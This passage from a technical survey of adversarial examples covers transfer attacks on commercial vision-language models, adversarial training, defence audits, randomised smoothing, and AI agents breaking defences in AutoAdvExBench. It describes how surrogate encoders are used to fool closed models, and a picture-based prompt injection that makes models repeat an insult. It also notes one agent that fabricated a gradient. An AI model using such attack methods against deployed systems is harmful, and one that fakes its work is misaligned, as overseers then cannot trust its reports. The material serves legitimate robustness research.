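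Liu and colleagues also sent their altered photographs to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service. They knew nothing about its model or training data, and they did not train a surrogate on its answers. Some of the photographs were designed to get a chosen label. Clarifai returned labels unrelated to the real content for 76% of those made with four networks and 57% of those made with one. It returned labels close to the chosen one for 18% and 2% respectively. For example, Clarifai labelled a photograph of a dogsled, altered so that the researchers' own networks saw a rose hip, with words including "cherry", "branch" and "fruit". The researchers judged by eye which labels counted as close, so these percentages are approximate.

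### One perturbation for many pictures

A single perturbation can also work on many photographs. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for one vector v that changes a network's label for most photographs. Their program starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of photographs. Whenever adding v to a photograph fails to change its label, the program finds the smallest extra change that does, adds it to v, and shrinks v if it exceeds a size limit. The program goes through the set repeatedly until v changes the labels of enough photographs.

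The researchers computed the perturbation v from 10,000 photographs, limited it to changing each pixel value by at most 10 of 255 levels, and tested it on 50,000 other photographs. It changed the label of 77.8% to 93.7% of them, depending on the network. On networks it was not made for, the same v changed 39.2% to 74.0% of the labels. Anyone who has such a perturbation can therefore attack a new picture on an unfamiliar network without computing anything more.

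On CaffeNet, a network similar to AlexNet, a universal perturbation with a limited L2 norm changed 85% of labels, while random vectors of the same length changed only 10%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the shortest adversarial perturbations for different photographs lay mostly within a small set of directions. A random combination of the 100 most important directions changed nearly 38% of labels on new photographs.

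This explains why one perturbation works on many pictures, but not why it transfers between networks, because the test used only one network. The researchers also made five universal perturbations for GoogLeNet, and the cosine of the angle between any two was at most 0.1. If almost perpendicular perturbations can all fool one network, two networks with almost perpendicular gradients may still be vulnerable to the same perturbation.

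### What predicts transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived conditions for transfer by treating the target's loss as a straight line near the input. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the input, and θ the angle between g and the surrogate's gradient. If the attacker takes a step of L2 length ε along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by about

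ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

A target with a larger ‖g‖ is more sensitive to small changes, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. This could produce lopsided transfer like that between Szegedy and colleagues' network and linear classifier. The factor cos θ measures how well the two gradients align. For the pair of four-pixel classifiers it is 0.8, so the perturbation that lowered one score by 0.6 lowered the other by 0.48.

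The third factor is how much the surrogate's loss would vary if it were trained on a different sample of data. A complex surrogate's loss can have many small peaks that depend on its training set. A search for an adversarial example may stop at one of these peaks, and the example may then fail to fool even a model of the same design trained on other data. Demontis and colleagues found that simpler surrogates usually worked better. They also looked for inputs that the surrogate misclassified with high confidence, instead of the smallest change that caused an error, because confident errors transfer more often, as the enlarged MNIST digits had suggested.

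The experiments covered handwritten digits, face recognition and Android malware detection, with models ranging from logistic regression to deep networks. The same factors predicted how well poisoning attacks transferred. This matters to people who alter their own pictures before publishing them, since they rarely know which model will learn from the pictures.

### Transfer to commercial vision-language models

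Vision-language models answer questions about pictures. In most of them, an encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, which a language model then processes. Many use encoders trained in advance, such as CLIP, which learned to match pictures with text. Attackers can download CLIP and similar encoders and use them as surrogates for a commercial model whose encoder is secret.

An attacker who wants a commercial model to describe something that isn't in a picture chooses a second picture that shows it. The attacker then perturbs the original, within a limit ε, until several public encoders encode both pictures as nearly the same numbers. If the commercial model's encoder responds similarly, the model will describe the perturbed original as if it were the second picture.

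Such attacks often fail. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) used three CLIP encoders as surrogates against Claude 3.5. Its altered pictures misled the model 67% of the time but produced the intended content only 26% of the time. An earlier attack's rates were 52% and 7%. As with Liu and colleagues' ImageNet networks, causing some error was much easier than causing a chosen one. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that direct transfer works less well against commercial models because they differ more from the surrogates. Its tests on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4 therefore combined several surrogates with random variations of the input.

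Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* that earlier attacks had limited success on commercial models partly because they relied on a single summary of each whole picture. Their attack also matches small regions of the two pictures, so that the perturbation carries more detail about the chosen content. They vary the brightness and colour balance while computing the perturbation, aiming to make it less dependent on any one encoder. They report that this attack consistently outperformed earlier ones on both open and commercial models.

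Transfer is not limited to pictures, and inputs that get one language model past its safety training sometimes work on others too.

Even a strong attack can work well on one model and poorly on another. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) made perturbations with one version of CLIP and tested them on other models that match pictures with captions. When the task was to find the right caption for a picture, the attack succeeded 83.52% of the time on another version of CLIP but only 32.01% of the time on ALBEF, a model of a different design. For finding the right picture for a caption, the rates were 84.67% and 49.91%. An attack's success rate on one model is therefore a poor guide to its success rate on another, which is a particular problem for anyone trying to fool a camera without knowing what model it uses.

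## Training models on adversarial examples

Adversarial training generates adversarial examples against a model while the model is still learning, and trains it to label them correctly. No other known defence does as well on the standard tests, but the best image classifiers trained this way still get about a quarter of CIFAR-10 pictures wrong under attack.

### The first attempts

Szegedy and colleagues trained on adversarial examples to improve accuracy on ordinary digits rather than to defend against attacks. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced some with new ones, and mixed the pool into the MNIST training set. A network with two layers of 100 units misclassified less than 1.2% of ordinary test digits, compared with 1.6% using weight decay alone and about 1.3% using dropout, which switches off random units during training. The method helped only when they also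 perturbed the outputs of each layer and trained the layers above on the results.

With FGSM to make examples cheaply, Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a weighted mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss on FGSM examples:

α·J(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)·J(θ, x + ε·sign(g), y)

α was set to 0.5 and never tuned. The program recalculates the gradient g at every step, so the examples always target the current model.

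For logistic regression, the second term has an exact formula. Let the label y be 1 or −1. The ordinary loss is log(1 + e^(−y(w·x + b))). An FGSM step moves the score toward the wrong class by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights, so the loss becomes

log(1 + e^(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

(The paper also multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y, which is right only when y = 1.) The penalty resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss, except that it sits inside the logarithm, where its effect fades once the model is confident enough. With the earlier weights (2, −3, 1) and ε = 0.2, ε‖w‖₁ is 1.2. For a positive example with a score of 10, the adversarial loss is only 0.00015, because no allowed perturbation could change the answer. Weight decay with a coefficient of 0.2 would still add 1.2 to the loss.

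In a deep network, weight decay overestimates the damage a perturbation can do even more, because a single perturbation can't align with the weights of every unit at once. Goodfellow and colleagues successfully used adversarial training with ε = 0.25 on maxout networks, but when they applied L1 weight decay to the first layer, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too strong and left training error above 5%.

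Adversarial training lowered a maxout network's error on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network averaged 0.78%. Error on FGSM examples fell much further, from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the adversarially trained network misclassified an FGSM example, it was still 81.4% confident on average.

As a control, the researchers trained networks on random noise of the same maximum size. Networks trained with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, and those trained with noise spread evenly between −ε and ε misclassified 90.4%. Because random changes mostly cancel out, a network learns little from them about the direction an attacker would choose.

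### Why one step is not enough

The 17.9% was measured with the same one-step attack that the network trained on. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, extended the method to ImageNet and found that it gave robustness to single-step attacks. They also noticed that some models did better on adversarial pictures than on ordinary ones, an effect they called label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, and the models had learned to infer the label from the perturbation.

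A network can also resist FGSM if its loss rises and then falls as the input changes. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the loss until the change reaches 0.1, then lowers it, so that at 0.3 the loss is below its starting value. With ε = 0.3, FGSM changes the pixel by 0.3 in one step and misses the peak, but an attack with smaller steps finds it. Training on FGSM examples lowers the loss only where the single step ends, so it doesn't discourage peaks between that point and the original input.

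Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large ε had no robustness to multi-step attacks. With a small ε, the loss was often nearly linear, so one step was enough. They also cite an earlier paper to show how misleading an FGSM test can be. It reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, but an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture the same uniform grey.

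### Training against the worst case

Mądry and colleagues started from what a robust model should achieve. They wanted the parameters θ that minimise

E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over pictures x with labels y, L is the loss and δ is a perturbation within the limit. This is a min-max problem. The inner maximisation is an attack, and the outer minimisation is training. If the loss is small for every allowed δ, no allowed attack can succeed.

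Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so they approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). For an L-infinity limit, training goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training pictures and change every pixel by a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each picture, and shift every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
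3. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit. Keep it within the valid range too. (This is the projection.)
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Update the network's weights to reduce the loss on the resulting pictures, then take the next batch.

On CIFAR-10 they used seven repetitions with ε = 8 and α = 2, both measured in brightness levels out of 255. A pixel that starts at 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108.

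Step 5 treats the perturbed picture as fixed, although a change in the weights would also change the best attack. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but the adversarial loss fell steadily in practice.

The bigger worry is that PGD might miss much worse perturbations. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual pictures. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack that relies only on gradients. They acknowledged that their search supported this conjecture but did not prove it.

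The network also has to be big enough. When they trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave up and put every picture in the same class. Their widest CIFAR-10 network did much better:

| Attack on the PGD-trained network (ε = 8/255) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a separately trained robust copy | 64.2% |
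| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |

This was a large advance in 2017. On MNIST, a network trained with a similar method kept 89.3% accuracy at ε = 0.3 under the strongest attack tried. The CIFAR-10 network still failed more than half the time under attack, and it was less accurate on ordinary pictures than the same design trained normally, which reached 95.2%.

### Computation and data

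Each PGD step needs its own gradient calculation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

Much of adversarial training can be done with less computation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained first on shrunken images with a one-step attack, then briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack. On ImageNet, using one step instead of three in the first stage halved the computation and left robust accuracy at 52.5%. One-step training is evidently useful if stronger attacks follow it, at least at the small perturbation limit of 4/255 used here.

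Adversarial training also needs more data, as Schmidt and colleagues' theorem suggests. With too few pictures, a network's robustness on new pictures starts to decline while its training loss is still falling. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, call synthetic pictures arguably the most effective remedy so far. These come from diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, but researchers now train on tens or hundreds of millions of generated ones.

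### The loss of ordinary accuracy

Some of the accuracy lost on ordinary pictures may be unavoidable. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2019 that such a loss is unavoidable in an artificial problem with two classes, labelled 1 and −1. One input equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Many other inputs are each only weakly related to the label.

Suppose there are 10,000 faint inputs, each with a mean of 0.03 times the label (+1 or −1) and independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. One of them alone barely predicts the label, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right class about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every input by 0.06 toward the wrong class reverses the sign of the average in most cases, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong input is right 95% of the time,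 with or without the attack.

In this problem, any classifier with an error rate of δ on ordinary inputs has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ, where 19 is 0.95/0.05. A classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs is therefore at most 19% accurate under attack. The faint inputs are what Ilyas and colleagues call useful but non-robust features, and a robust classifier has to ignore them.

The proof works only if the strong input is sometimes wrong. If it always matched the label, one classifier could be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Photographs may contain robust clues good enough for both, as human vision suggests. In that case, the loss of accuracy seen in practice would be due more to training methods and limited data than to an unavoidable trade-off.

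TRADES, a training method that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published in the same year, lets the designer choose how much accuracy to give up. It splits the robust error into pictures that the model gets wrong anyway and pictures that it gets right but that lie too close to a boundary. It then minimises

L(f(x), y) + β · max over allowed δ of D(f(x), f(x + δ))

where f(x) stands for the model's class probabilities and D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first term rewards correct answers on ordinary pictures. The second penalises any change of answer near them, whether or not the original answer was right. A larger β buys robustness at the expense of accuracy. In a comparison on one small CIFAR-10 network in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022), TRADES was slightly ahead of plain PGD training on both counts, with 80.5% against 79.4% on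 ordinary pictures and 49.4% against 48.7% under attack.

Papers on robust models seldom report what an ordinary model would have scored. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, made this comparison for 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defences with a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack. The robust models lost an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points of accuracy compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, depending on the picture collection and the type of limit. The loss was greatest on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. About half of the comparisons used a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. Excluding those comparisons, the range was 4 to 14 points.

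### Would more computation solve it?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far the method could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic pictures, and fitted formulas such as

loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures and the other symbols are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow. E remains however large they get. The full version also adjusts for the quality of the synthetic pictures.

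According to the formulas, earlier researchers had used networks too large for their training sets. By balancing the two better, Bartoldson and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of 73.71% on CIFAR-10, about three points above the earlier record, and 93.68% on ordinary pictures. The run took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. But robust accuracy levels off near 90% on their curve, and they estimate reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

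This extrapolation covers a billionfold increase in computation and assumes that nobody finds a better method. Still, it suggests that brute force is hopeless even for pictures only 32 pixels wide.

The team then tested whether people could do better than 90%. Three members looked at the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled the best network and recognised about 64% of them on average. If they could also recognise every picture that the network got right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

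The match is suggestive, but three researchers from one team are a small sample, and the assumption about the other 7,371 pictures is generous. On the other hand, the attack targeted the network, not the people. The blurriness of CIFAR-10 explains only part of the researchers' errors, since they scored about 25 points higher on the same pictures before the attack.

Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the altered pictures invalid because the labelled object was no longer recognisable. In 39% of these, most viewers made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had in effect turned the object into a different animal or vehicle. A perfect score on the usual test, which includes such pictures, is therefore not a sensible goal. With the invalid pictures removed, the network scored 79.49%, still well below the estimate for people, which rose to 96.46%.

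### The current records

The best entries on RobustBench come from Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*. They took networks that had already gone through adversarial training and added a step that suppresses small variations of each internal feature around its average. These variations contribute little to ordinary accuracy, but attacks exploit them. On CIFAR-10 the step raised Bartoldson and colleagues' record from 73.71% to 75.28%. Bunzel lists the top entries as of July 2026:

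| Pictures | Largest change per pixel | Robust accuracy | Same model, ordinary pictures | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The leaderboard is incomplete. Wang, Li and colleagues had already reported 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, and 83.9% on ordinary pictures, with a billion-parameter network trained on about a billion captioned pictures from the web. Almost all the ImageNet models on the leaderboard used no extra data. The result suggests that training on a huge number of real, varied pictures helps a great deal, which experiments on CIFAR-10 alone could not have shown.

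On CIFAR-10, progress has nearly stopped. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey from October, still gives 74% as the state of the art. Besides using a diffusion model to generate pictures, Huang and colleagues rewarded the classifier for matching its representation of an attacked picture to the diffusion model's representation of the original. In one comparison, this raised robust accuracy from 67.31% to 67.86%.

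### Large pretrained models

Adversarial training has recently had a larger effect on models that connect pictures with text. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a version of CLIP adversarially from the start on web-scale data, instead of adjusting a finished model. Its robustness on ImageNet was about 20% above that of the best earlier models of this kind. They then built a vision-language model on it and trained that adversarially too.

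Adversarially fine-tuning an existing model takes much less computation than training one from scratch, but it provides less robustness. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes a method for training an existing CLIP model on perturbed web images and their captions. The model's robust accuracy averaged 35.61% across many datasets and three attacks, even though the attacks could change each pixel value by only 1/255 of its range.

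For language models, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much adversarial training a text classifier needs before a strong attack succeeds at most 10% of the time. In a spam-filtering task, larger models reached that target with less computation relative to their original training. No model of any size reached it when trained against a weaker attack that inserts random tokens, much as FGSM training had failed on images.

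### Thinking longer instead

A model that reasons before it answers can also use more computation on each input. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether this improves robustness in OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, without any adversarial training for the tasks. As the models reasoned longer, the success rate of many text attacks fell toward zero. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller open models, but only while the reasoning stayed hidden. If an attacker could access the intermediate steps, longer reasoning made the models less robust.

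Altered images were among the exceptions. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that adversarial images made for other models fooled a version of o1 46% of the time, and still did so 39% of the time at the longest reasoning that Zaremba and colleagues tested. McDonald and colleagues suspected that reasoning can't help much if the model's image encoder has already misread the image.

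They tested this by telling three vision-language models to ignore any text in a picture, while PGD altered the picture to make each model repeat an insult written in it. They used the attack's loss after 100 steps to measure how far it was from succeeding. The instruction raised this loss from 13.5 to 21.2 for the model that Wang, Xie and colleagues had trained adversarially throughout. For the model whose encoder had received only light adversarial training, the loss rose from 7.5 to 9.3, though the difference had almost vanished after 300 steps. For the model with no adversarial training, the loss fell from 6.4 to 2.9, and the attack later succeeded.

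## How defences are tested, and what can be guaranteed

A weak attack can overstate a defence's robust accuracy. Since 2017, several teams have re-tested published defences with attacks designed for each one, and most of the defences failed. A few defences instead have mathematical proofs of robustness, but these cover only small perturbations of a specified kind.

### Hidden gradients

The four-pixel classifier shows how a test can mislead. FGSM turned the slash (0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2) into (0.3, 0.7, 0.7, 0.3), which lowered its score from 0.6 to −0.6. Suppose a defender rounds every pixel to one decimal place before classifying the picture. Rounding is a step function, so its output stays constant over a range of inputs and then jumps. If a pixel goes from 0.2 to 0.201, neither the rounded picture nor the loss changes. The loss gradient with respect to the input is therefore zero, and FGSM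 leaves the picture unchanged.

The classifier looks perfectly robust on this test, but rounding doesn't change (0.3, 0.7, 0.7, 0.3), so that picture still scores −0.6 and fools the classifier. An attacker can find this picture by computing the gradient without the rounding, then trying the result on the full system.

Researchers call this gradient masking: the defence removes the useful gradient but not the adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use "obfuscated gradients" for cases where the defence's construction makes masking unavoidable. They describe three forms and a way around each:

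| Form | Cause | Way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | A step such as rounding, or numerical errors | Run the defence as it is, but substitute a smooth approximation of the step when computing the gradient |
| Stochastic gradients | Random changes to the input or the network | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | A long loop of calculations before the answer | Search only among inputs that the loop leaves unchanged |

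Masking can also arise accidentally from rounding, as it did in defensive distillation, an early defence. The defender trains a second network to reproduce the first one's probabilities, dividing the second network's scores by a constant such as 100 during training, and then removes the division. If the top score led the runner-up by 10 with the division, it leads by 1,000 without it. The runner-up's probability is then about e^−1000, which an ordinary computer rounds to zero, so the gradient is zero too. The inventors reported that distillation cut an attack's success rate from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner, in their 2016 paper on minimum perturbations, followed the gradient of the raw scores instead of the probabilities, and their attack succeeded every time.

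### Three audits

Some defences try to detect adversarial inputs and reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) evaded all ten detectors they tested. Five added no robustness against an attacker who knew about them, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. Six did much worse than their designers had believed even against an attack that was not designed to evade detection.

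One of the ten detectors was a separate network trained to tell altered digits from ordinary ones. It caught 98% of adversarial digits when the attacker ignored it. Carlini and Wagner then merged the classifier and the detector into a single function with an eleventh class, "adversarial", which scores highest whenever the detector flags the input. Any input that makes one of the ten digit classes score highest therefore fools both networks. Their attack on this function succeeded every time, with an average L2 distortion of 2.31, compared with about 2.05 for an undefended network.

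Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Under the new attacks, six of these had accuracies between 0% and 9%. The seventh kept 55%, but only because flaws in its implementation hindered an attack that should have defeated it completely. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training. One of them, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, kept 47%, about what its designers had reported.

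The same paper lists warning signs of masking:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.
- A larger perturbation limit does not raise the success rate.
- Some pictures survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, showed that defences that add random noise can mask gradients without showing any of these signs. Researchers had mistakenly begun to treat a defence with none of the signs as free of masking.

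By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included adaptive attacks, which are designed to break the specific defence being tested, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) nevertheless circumvented all thirteen of the defences they chose from recent conferences. In all but one case the defence's designers replied and accepted the result.

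The designers' own tests missed these weaknesses for different reasons. Some designers reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence and did not adapt it to their own. Others chose a loss for their attack that, even if maximised perfectly, would not have produced an adversarial example. Many of the original attacks were also needlessly complicated, and simpler ones did better.

One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, masked gradients on purpose. In each layer it keeps only the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the picture can alter which values survive and change the output abruptly. Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacking loss functions this hard to differentiate with black-box methods, which compare the outputs for nearby inputs instead of computing a gradient.

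They had picked defences that illustrated different ideas, so thirteen out of thirteen is not an estimate of how often defences fail in general. But they chose the defences before attacking them and reported every result.

### A standard test and its limits

Designing a new attack for every defence takes expertise, and the results are hard to compare. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), Croce and Hein therefore combined four attacks with fixed settings into AutoAttack, which the RobustBench leaderboard uses as its test. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size; one aims for any wrong answer and the other for particular wrong classes. The third looks for the smallest change that causes a wrong answer. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes to square patches and keeps the ones that help, without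 using gradients. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

For ordinary adversarially trained networks, AutoAttack is a stricter test than plain PGD. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists robust ImageNet models whose accuracy was 2 to 6 percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD with 100 steps. A fixed set of attacks can still miss the weakness of an unusual design, as happened with a defence from 2024.

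*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, describes a classifier that takes in noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions. It combines predictions from several of the network's layers using a rule called CrossMax, which reduces the influence of any single confident layer. The classifier kept more than 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack without adversarial training. Encouragingly, when the researchers started from a blank image and followed the gradient toward "cat", cat-like features appeared, as they often do with robust networks.

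Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the classifier with the released code and attacked it on 100 test pictures from each collection, with a limit of 8/255 per pixel:

| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
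| PGD on a copy that uses a plain average instead of CrossMax, transferred to the real defence | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with the gradient averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with further adjustments to the steps, draws and loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax while computing the perturbation, much as the attacker in the four-pixel example ignored the rounding. Zhang and colleagues used only existing techniques. A standard check would also have exposed the problem in advance. The check is to retrain the last layer so that every picture is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then run the original attack, which found only 60% of them.

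Fort discovered that the first version of the re-evaluation had a bug and used perturbations up to ten times the allowed size. The figures above come from the corrected version. They do not cover the larger, adversarially trained models on which Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported their best results, because those models were not public.

Newer defences still do worse against attackers who know about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested ways to clean up altered images on the shopping pages that AI agents browse. With JPEG compression as the defence, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about it and 8.3% against one who did.

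### Proof instead of testing

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a certain size can change the model's answer for a given input. Failed attacks can't prove this, because a different attack might succeed. The Lipschitz bounds on AlexNet provide such a proof, but only for perturbations too small to matter. Randomised smoothing certifies much larger perturbations and works with any classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee for it.

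To classify a picture x, the smoothed classifier makes many copies of x, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, and runs a classifier f on all of them. It outputs the class that f gives most often. p_A is the share of noisy copies that f puts in this winning class, A, and p_B is the share it puts in the runner-up, B.

Now an attacker moves x by a perturbation of L2 length r. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so only the noisy copies' position t along the direction of the move matters. The move shifts the mean of t from 0 to r and leaves its standard deviation at σ. High values of t become more common and low values rarer, so class A loses the most probability if f outputs A exactly where t is lowest.

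Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. In the worst case, f outputs A wherever t is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which gives A the right share before the move. After the move, A's share is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ)

Class B gains the most if f outputs B exactly where t is highest, and its share then rises to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ)

Since Φ always increases, A stays ahead as long as Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ. Solving for r shows that the answer can't change if r is less than

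R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) about −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. At exactly that distance, A and B each get half of the copies in the worst case. No one can prove a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone, because the classifier could be one that divides the space in this worst-case way.

With this method, Cohen and colleagues built an ImageNet classifier that was provably right on 49% of pictures under any perturbation with an L2 norm below 0.5. That is a small distance for a photograph, since changing every value in a 224-by-224 colour picture by one brightness level already gives an L2 norm of about 1.5. A larger σ extends the radius, but f then has to classify noisier pictures, which lowers p_A.

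The certificate also applies only to changes measured in a particular way. Gaussian smoothing protects a ball in the L2 norm, and *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work on other kinds of noise that protect regions of other shapes. An attacker can still make changes that fall outside the protected region. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites the "Shadow Attack" by Ghiasi and colleagues, which makes changes that are large in the norm but look like natural shading.

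A certificate guarantees only that nearby pictures get the same answer, which may be wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the same procedure to certify regions in which the smoothed classifier always gives the wrong answer.

Finally, the guarantee is probabilistic. Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the defender estimates it from a sample. If f puts all of 1,000 noisy copies in class A, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p_A is at least 0.993. With σ = 0.5, this limits R to about 1.23, however robust the classifier is. Classifying 1,000 copies also means that each prediction takes 1,000 times as much computation as usual.

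Adversarial training has held up in the audits but lacks a proof of robustness, while smoothing offers a proven but narrow guarantee. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no current defence combines provable guarantees, feasible scaling and practical robustness to the attacks deployed models face.

### Can AI systems do the auditing?

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks can't be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this with language models working as agents. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The agent gets the defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and succeeds if its altered pictures cut the defence's accuracy to less than half its usual level.

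Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the real defences, broke 11 of them. It got 31 of the 51 to run on its inputs, obtained a gradient for 22, and made FGSM work on 13 and PGD on 11. Gradient masking was a common obstacle. For one defence, an agent made up a gradient unrelated to the classifier, so the attack failed. Some failures were due more to old software than to the difficulty of the attack. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of TensorFlow.

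In the final version of the benchmark, published in July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and several agents together broke 37%. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these rates are better read as a minimum. In *Claudini* (2026), agents wrote new attack algorithms for language models that outperformed more than 30 published methods. The agents made them mostly by recombining and tuning those methods. The paper proposes that every new defence should at least withstand this kind of automated search.

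Automation helps most when success is easy to measure. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that research on language models has moved to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate than adversarial images. An attacker may change each pixel of an image by at most 8/255, and the label is either right or wrong. Attackers of language models may write anything, and a "harmful" answer has no formal definition, so researchers often use another model as the judge. Companies also update their models without notice, which makes results difficult to reproduce. Because the field did not solve the simpler image problem in ten years, Rando and colleagues see little hope of solving the vaguer one, and they recommend more work on narrow, well-defined problems.

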